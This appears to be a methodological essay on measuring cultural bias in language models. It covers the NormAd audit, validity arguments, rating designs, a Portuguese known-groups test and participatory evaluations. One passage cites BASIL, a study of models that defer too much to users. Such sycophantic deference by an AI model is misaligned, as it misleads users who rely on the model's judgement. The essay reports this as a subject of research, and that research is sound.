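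The evidence for differences between regions is weaker. In the preprint, the best models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic ones. The audit tested newer models and gave them only the country as context. With each label weighted equally, accuracy ranged from 49 percent for Latin America to 58 percent for the Confucian countries. English-speaking countries came third, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. Gifts were the hardest topic in both the preprint and the audit, and models varied widely on them. Gemma-4B judged the behavior acceptable in all 22 Latin American stories in which someone breaks a rule about gifts, while Gemini did so in one.

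*NormAd* describes the benchmark as "merely serving as a proxy for *measuring* adaptability rather than prescribing cultural standards". Later users have relied on the labels for more than this. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too much to users, first asks a model to judge a story without telling it the country. It then names the country as evidence and treats the dataset's label for that country as the "ground truth". This makes sense for a story about a custom that the country really has, though the study notes that people within a country may disagree. In Maria's story, though, learning that she is in Peru gives no reason to switch to "Neither", so a model that updated its beliefs correctly would seem to have ignored the evidence.

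Rao and colleagues have since corrected the dataset, and the audit used the corrected release. The earlier version had 2,633 stories, 815 of them Neutral. The corrected release has 797 Neutral stories, 219 of them regenerated. A keyword search by Singh and colleagues suggests that ten of the regenerated stories reveal whether the action is acceptable, compared with one of the originals, but excluding those ten hardly changed the results. Better stories can't solve the country-level problem, because even a perfectly written Neutral story needs its rule. The audit recommends that any successor label applicability explicitly, define every answer, and report the two decisions separately, along with the conflation gap.

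## What a valid measure of cultural bias would require

Even a flawless etiquette benchmark would measure only how well a model knows a country's manners. Researchers often use such scores, like survey scores, to support the stronger claim that language models are biased towards some cultures and against others. Cultural alignment is how close a model is to a culture, whereas cultural bias means that a model treats some people worse than it should because of their culture. Researchers must therefore say how a model should treat people before they can measure its bias.

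### Unequal distance and unfair treatment

Suppose three countries average 2, 5 and 9 on a ten-point survey question. The only answer equally far from 2 and 5 is 3.5, and the only answer equally far from 5 and 9 is 7. No single default answer is equally near all three countries, so whatever the model answers, a researcher can truthfully report that it is closer to one culture than to another. The table gives the distances for four imaginary models, whose answers can include half points.

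| Model's answer | Distance from 2 | Distance from 5 | Distance from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or 9, chosen by coin toss | 3.5 on average | 3.5 on average | 3.5 on average |

The coin-tossing model is equally far from all three countries, but only because it is farther from the middle one than a model that answers 5.5. It is no closer to the other two. Equal distance is therefore a poor standard even where a model can reach it. On a map with two axes, any three countries that don't lie on one line have a point equally far from all of them. A fourth country would be the same distance from that point only by luck, and Tao and colleagues compared their models with 107 countries.

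A consistent lean across many questions, such as the models' tendency towards secular and self-expressive answers, still needs an explanation. It becomes evidence of bias once a researcher names the standard it breaks. One possible standard is that an assistant should take no side on moral questions that divide its users. Another is that it should be equally useful to all of them. A model that refuses to rate abortion meets the first standard on that question, but it could fail the second by giving Chileans worse medical advice than Australians. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, 2025) starts from a specific harm, that simplified pictures of the world's cultures come to seem normal, and proposes ways to measure how much and how well models represent different groups. A model could do well on those measures without sharing any country's average opinions.

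A model can do harm by matching the majority's view. Suppose that 80 percent of a country's people say homosexuality is never justifiable. A model that gave the same answer would score well on alignment, but it might condemn a gay teenager there who asked it for help. A model without accurate information about majority opinion could also do harm, for instance by urging the teenager to come out to the whole family. Good advice here requires that information, but the model doesn't have to endorse the majority's opinion. A survey of the model's default answers doesn't test whether it has the information or gives good advice.

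### A validity argument for one claim

Claims of bias are easier to test when they are narrow. One example is the claim that a particular model gives worse advice about caring for ageing parents to users in Indonesia than to users in the United States. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, set out a two-part method that suits such a claim, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adapts it to machine-learning benchmarks. The researcher first writes an interpretation/use argument, which lists every inference from the raw scores to the conclusion or decision. The researcher then makes a validity argument by checking whether that list is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible.

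Cronbach and Meehl had already asked researchers to publish their chain of inference. Kane adds that the chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so extensive evidence for one step can't make up for a gap elsewhere. By this rule, a thousand more survey questions would not strengthen the claim about Indonesian users if nobody has checked that survey answers predict advice.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that Kane's rule assumes a chain of inferences, while evidence about AI often comes from separate studies that are combined later. One team might show that a model's default answers resemble Finland's, and another that a different model misjudges Indonesian customs about gifts. Together, these findings don't show that Indonesian families get bad advice, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion. The studies used different models and tasks, and neither looked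 at advice to families.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that theorists like Kane use "validity" for two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for some purpose. The distinction is useful here because whether Indonesians get worse advice is a separate question from whether an Indonesian clinic should stop using the model. The clinic also has to consider what its patients would use instead. But a measure of bias can't fully separate the two concerns, because calling advice "worse" already involves a judgement about how the model ought to behave.

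### Deciding what good advice is

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of measurement, adapted from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term such as "good advice". The systematized concept is one explicit definition, with a list of observable signs. The instruments are the rating forms, instructions and scoring rules, and the measurements are the resulting numbers. They argue that machine-learning researchers often go from the background concept to an instrument without defining the systematized concept, which makes it hard to know what the numbers measure.

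Writing the definition down separately also lets people without technical training dispute it. Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. A researcher might list comparisons with animals and diseases as signs of such text. A disabled person could point out that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission few people would notice by reading a classifier's code.

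For advice about parents, a first definition might say that a reply is good if it is medically sound, proposes something the family can do, and takes account of what the user and the relatives feel they owe the parent. A recommendation to look at nearby care homes fails if there are none. People in both countries should criticise this definition before anyone collects ratings. The definition should also state that agreement with the national view of filial duty does not count. An Indonesian daughter who wants a care home for her father against her brothers' wishes needs help with that, even if most Indonesians would side with her brothers.

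Few benchmark designers take all these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are uncertain because reviewers often disagreed. When two reviewers coded the same papers, their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.524, which for a yes-or-no question means they gave the same answer about 76 percent of the time.

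### Users, situations and a local yardstick

The claim concerns people who ask a chatbot about their parents, and in Indonesia these users are probably younger and better educated than the average adult. A sample also has to include different groups of these users, such as sons and daughters, Javanese Muslims and Balinese Hindus, and people who live with their parents and people who send money from abroad. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality and be easier to act on. If poorly educated users get worse advice in both countries, researchers who compare national averages could mistake a bias related to schooling for a cultural one.

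Cultural bias can also be confused with weaker performance in a particular language. Some Indonesians write to chatbots in Indonesian, others in Javanese or English. If the same person gets good advice in English and bad advice in Indonesian, better training in Indonesian may solve the problem. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends that every benchmark report who wrote its material, which language variety they used, how it was translated, and whether minority groups are represented.

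The situations should come from real life, but Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Asking users in each country for problems they have actually faced is better than translating American questions into Indonesian, which would be cheap but misleading. BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge in 16 countries, contains a Chinese question about the main dish at Thanksgiving, a holiday that people in China don't celebrate. Replaying users' old chats with a new model would not work because, as Wallach and colleagues explain, what a user writes next depends on the system's last response. Software that simulates users would avoid this problem, but it needs its own validation.

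If the problems come from different countries, the Indonesian ones may simply be harder, and Indonesians may also be more generous or stricter raters. A researcher can reduce both difficulties by having experienced local advisers answer the same questions, and mixing their replies with the model's so that raters don't know which is which. With $H$ for the advisers' average rating and $M$ for the model's, the measure of bias is then

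$$B = (H_\text{Indonesia} - M_\text{Indonesia}) - (H_\text{US} - M_\text{US})$$

Suppose that on a seven-point scale, Americans rate their local advisers 6.0 and the model 5.8, while Indonesians rate theirs 6.4 and the model 5.6. The model's ratings differ by only 0.2 points between the two countries. But the model scores 0.8 points below local advisers in Indonesia and 0.2 below them in the United States, so $B$ is 0.6.

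This calculation assumes that the advisers are equally good in both countries and that one step on the scale means the same to both groups of raters. The second assumption is weaker than scalar invariance, which comparing raw averages requires, because a general tendency to give high ratings cancels out.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

Users might rate a reply highly because it is fluent and friendly, regardless of how good its advice is. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a way to detect this. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates all the results. In the invented example below, Indonesian users and a panel of Indonesian care workers each rate 200 of the model's replies for fluency and for fit with the family's circumstances. The bracketed numbers on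 the diagonal are reliabilities.

| | Fit, users | Fluency, users | Fit, panel | Fluency, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, users | (0.80) | | | |
| Fluency, users | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| Fit, panel | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.75) | |
| Fluency, panel | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.90) |

Users and panel agree well on fluency, with a correlation of 0.70. Their ratings of fit correlate at 0.45, which is convergent evidence because it exceeds the correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 between different traits rated by different people. But the users' ratings of fit correlate more strongly, at 0.65, with their own ratings of fluency. To a large extent, these users gave one overall impression twice, so a bias score built on their ratings of fit would partly measure how good the model's Indonesian is. Correcting for imperfect reliability doesn't remove the problem, because it raises the 0.45 to 0.58 but also the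 0.65 to 0.79.

The methods must differ substantially for the table to be very informative. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes such tables for language models, with direct, paraphrased and translated prompts as the methods. Agreement between the answers to a question and its paraphrase is closer to reliability than to validity, because both versions have the same format and most of the same content.

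Measures of values have agreed poorly when the methods differ more. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier project, STONIC, that gave models a standard 40-question values questionnaire and also had them complete texts about concrete situations. The typical rank correlation between a model's two value profiles was 0.04.

For comparison, *EviDial* (2026), a study of automatic depression screening, examined nine symptoms under five protocols. Correlations averaged 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Campbell and Fiske looked for this pattern, with higher correlations for the same symptom, though *EviDial* warns that such correlations don't establish construct validity by themselves. The corresponding figures were 0.84 and 0.51 for the Chinese data, but 0.55 and 0.05 for the English data.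 The two datasets came from different sources and used different instruments, so the differences between them may have nothing to do with language. A study of Indonesian and American users would face the same difficulty, and should at least build a separate correlation table for each country.

### More situations, not more repeats

Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio adds the variation between prompts to the variation between repeated runs. For planning a study, it is more useful to keep the sources of error apart, because a researcher can reduce each by a different means. If every rater judges replies to every situation in every wording, and leaving out interactions, the standard error of a country's average shortfall is

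$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_s n_w n_r n_k}}$$

where the subscripts stand for situations ($s$), wordings ($w$), raters ($r$) and repeated runs ($k$), and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining random variation. Say the variances are 0.5 for situations, 0.1 for wordings, 0.3 for raters and 0.6 for the rest.

| Situations | Wordings | Raters | Runs | Standard error |
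|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 6 | 20 | 1 | 0.21 |

Using twenty times as many runs makes almost no difference, because the number of runs affects only the last term, which is already tiny. Didenko and colleagues cite a real analysis in which going from one run to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient, a measure of how dependable the scores are, only from 0.347 to 0.365.

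The measure of bias compares two countries, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large as a single country's if their errors are independent. The bias of 0.6 calculated above would be 1.4 standard errors in the smaller design, which could easily be due to chance, and 2.0 in the larger one, which is borderline. A reliable answer for Balinese daughters in particular would require an even larger sample.

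### Portuguese models as known groups

No models are known in advance to be more Indonesian or Chilean than others, so the closest thing to a known-groups test compares two models that differ only in that one has had extra training for a particular language or country. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, compared Meta's Llama models with the Gervásio versions, which were trained further on Portuguese.

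Branco and colleagues' test, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 questions written by nine Portuguese students and checked by a separate team. Each has a short factual answer that anyone who grew up in Portugal should know. The questions never name the country, since people rarely name it in conversation. For example, one asks what year the republican revolution took place. For comparison, Branco and colleagues made a Portuguese version of BLEnD with 232 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture.

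| Model | Tuguesice-PT | With Portugal named | BLEnD-PT | With Portugal named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |

On the new test, the large Gervásio model beat its Llama counterpart by 14.07 percentage points, compared with 1.72 on BLEnD-PT. Branco and colleagues conclude that their guidelines produce tests that separate specialised models from general ones. This is convincing for the large models, because their gap on the new test is 46 questions, or nearly four standard errors. But neither test separated the small models, which differed by 1.52 points (five questions) on the new test and 1.29 points (three questions) on BLEnD-PT.

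When the models were told that the Tuguesice-PT questions were about Portugal, both Llama models did slightly better than the Gervásio models. The gap when Portugal wasn't named therefore seems to arise because the extra training made the large model more likely to assume that a question in Portuguese is about Portugal, not because it taught the model more of the facts tested. A Portuguese user may want the model to assume this, and the questions' European Portuguese is a clue to the country. But the guidelines required questions to have a different answer in other Portuguese-speaking countries. A model that replied "Do you mean in Portugal or in Brazil?" would be marked wrong, although that might be the best reply for an assistant with users in both countries.

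The guidelines also favoured questions that ChatGPT and similar models got wrong. This leaves room for future models to improve, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how often a general model misunderstands a Portuguese user.

A test of advice can use people as the known groups. Researchers could give Indonesian raters some replies by experienced Indonesian advisers and some by equally experienced Americans who know nothing about Indonesia, translated by the same person. If the raters did not rate the Indonesian advisers' replies higher, their ratings would be useless for detecting cultural bias in a model, however reliable they were.

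### What happened to the families

Ratings measure what people think of advice when they read it. A month later, researchers could ask the users whether they had followed it, how their relatives reacted and whether they would ask again. The answers would be evidence of predictive validity. Care homes, pensions and family size differ between Indonesia and the United States, so outcomes would differ even if the advice were perfect. Researchers would therefore again need a local comparison, in which some randomly chosen users get the human adviser's reply instead of the model's.

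Outcome measures contain error too. If the users' later reports had a reliability of 0.5 and the ratings had a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect relationship between advice and outcome would appear as a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.63$. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) splits its human ratings of 2,500 replies into random halves to estimate their reliability, then corrects for it. It also counts features that need no rater, such as the length of a reply and its disclaimers. Similar counts could reveal, for instance, that Indonesians mostly get generic suggestions to see a doctor.

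### Repairing surveys, replacing them or claiming less

The design above would take months and answer one question about one model. Researchers disagree about whether this much work is necessary, and some think better questionnaires would be enough.

Didenko and colleagues made the most thorough recent attempt to repair the survey approach. Their benchmark turns the Inglehart–Welzel axes into 224 short scenarios, one for every combination of seven topics, four roles (such as adviser or judge) and eight kinds of value. In each scenario, a model chooses between two legitimate courses of action. They tested 20 models, 11 of them in Russian as well. Changing the framing moved absolute scores by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same across roles, topics, languages and temperature settings.

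That is a real gain in reliability, and Didenko and colleagues report that only three of 14 earlier instruments had such evidence. But the stable ranking could come from the order of the two options, which they kept fixed. Of the 141 items where a word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option, it came second in 129. A model that leaned towards second options by 10 percentage points on all 141 would gain about 8 points, whatever the role or topic. They mention a pilot that found no substantial order effect, but its size and results are lost, and they plan to run the test again with the order balanced. The test can rank models from less to more secular, but no people have taken it, so it can't place any model nearer to Russians than to Americans.

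Meyer and colleagues, whom Didenko and colleagues also cite, found a more general obstacle to repairing such measures. Many questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am tidy" and "I am messy". In people, agreement with one kind correlates negatively with agreement with the other (−0.69 to −0.82), but in 56 language models the correlations were positive (0.61 to 0.81). Response habits accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's. Scenarios with two substantive options avoid this particular problem, but the result is a strong reason not to assume that a questionnaire that works for people will work for models.

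Other researchers would replace questionnaires with the judgement of the people concerned. For Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, 37 people in Pakistan, India and Sri Lanka wrote prompts for pictures of their own cultures, judged the results alone, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. The participants' comments fell under five headings:

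- **Incorrectness:** a real thing looks wrong, such as the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka.
- **Missingness:** something expected never appears, such as beaches in pictures of an island.
- **Specificity:** the details belong to another group, such as a sari from the wrong region.
- **Coherence:** the parts don't go together, such as people boating at a Sikh temple.
- **Connotation:** the picture suggests something unwelcome, as when every Pakistani man has a beard.

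A researcher could look up the answer only for incorrectness, and the participants didn't always agree about the rest. In the Pakistani workshop, one person wanted pictures of women to show the culture "as opposed to a small minority of women", and another replied that one picture in four could show a woman in modern dress. A participant from Kashmir noted that Muslim women in hijabs are the majority there, though they might add diversity to pictures of other places. Both points are about what standard to judge the pictures by, and an average rating would have hidden them.

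Workshops are better for finding kinds of failure than for estimating how common each one is. If one person in five would notice a problem, the chance that at least one of 11 participants notices it is $1 - 0.8^{11}$, or 91 percent. But 11 people are too few to show whether the true share is one in five or two in five. Discussion also changes people's minds, so their later judgements are no longer independent. Qadri and colleagues accept that the method is hard to scale and don't claim that their results hold elsewhere. The participants were also unfamiliar with some customs in their own country. One described egg-breaking contests at Nauroz in Skardu, while another had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi.

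The study concerned images, but others have taken a similar approach to text. For *TALES* (2025), people from across India helped list the ways that stories by language models misrepresent their cultures, and a larger group of annotators then applied the list. This gets around part of the counting problem. *TALES* also found that models could answer separate questions about a culture and still fail to use that knowledge when writing a story. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities first discussed some examples for an hour. Each then judged 40 stories alone, and 15 focus group sessions followed, so the researchers have a record of individual judgements from before the focus groups. It is uncertain how cheaply such work can be done. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) suggests collecting some preferences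 online, but found that live discussion brought out deeper concerns.

The most modest option is the localization that Zhou and colleagues favour, in which researchers test only whether one application suits a stated audience. The developer must specify what the application should do, and the right behaviour may differ between applications even for the same person. A recipe app can safely suggest local substitutes for an ingredient, but a health chatbot might stereotype patients if it adapted its advice to their presumed culture, so it may do better to ask them.

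In Kane's terms, a local claim is easier to defend because it involves fewer inferences, but it leaves some reasonable questions unanswered. For example, a ministry choosing one model for schools, clinics and tax offices wants to know how the candidates compare across all three, and Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must check validity again in each new context.

Local tests with a standard set by the users are currently the soundest basis for a claim of bias, because they measure the harm directly, as the test of parental advice does. Surveys could still be useful as a cheap first screening, but someone has to show that they predict anything. One could measure how far each of 20 models' survey answers are from Indonesian averages, and compare that with how far each model's advice falls short of local advisers'. With 20 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be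 statistically significant. If it did, and if the same held for other countries and other kinds of advice, a ministry could use the survey to narrow its list of models before paying for local tests.
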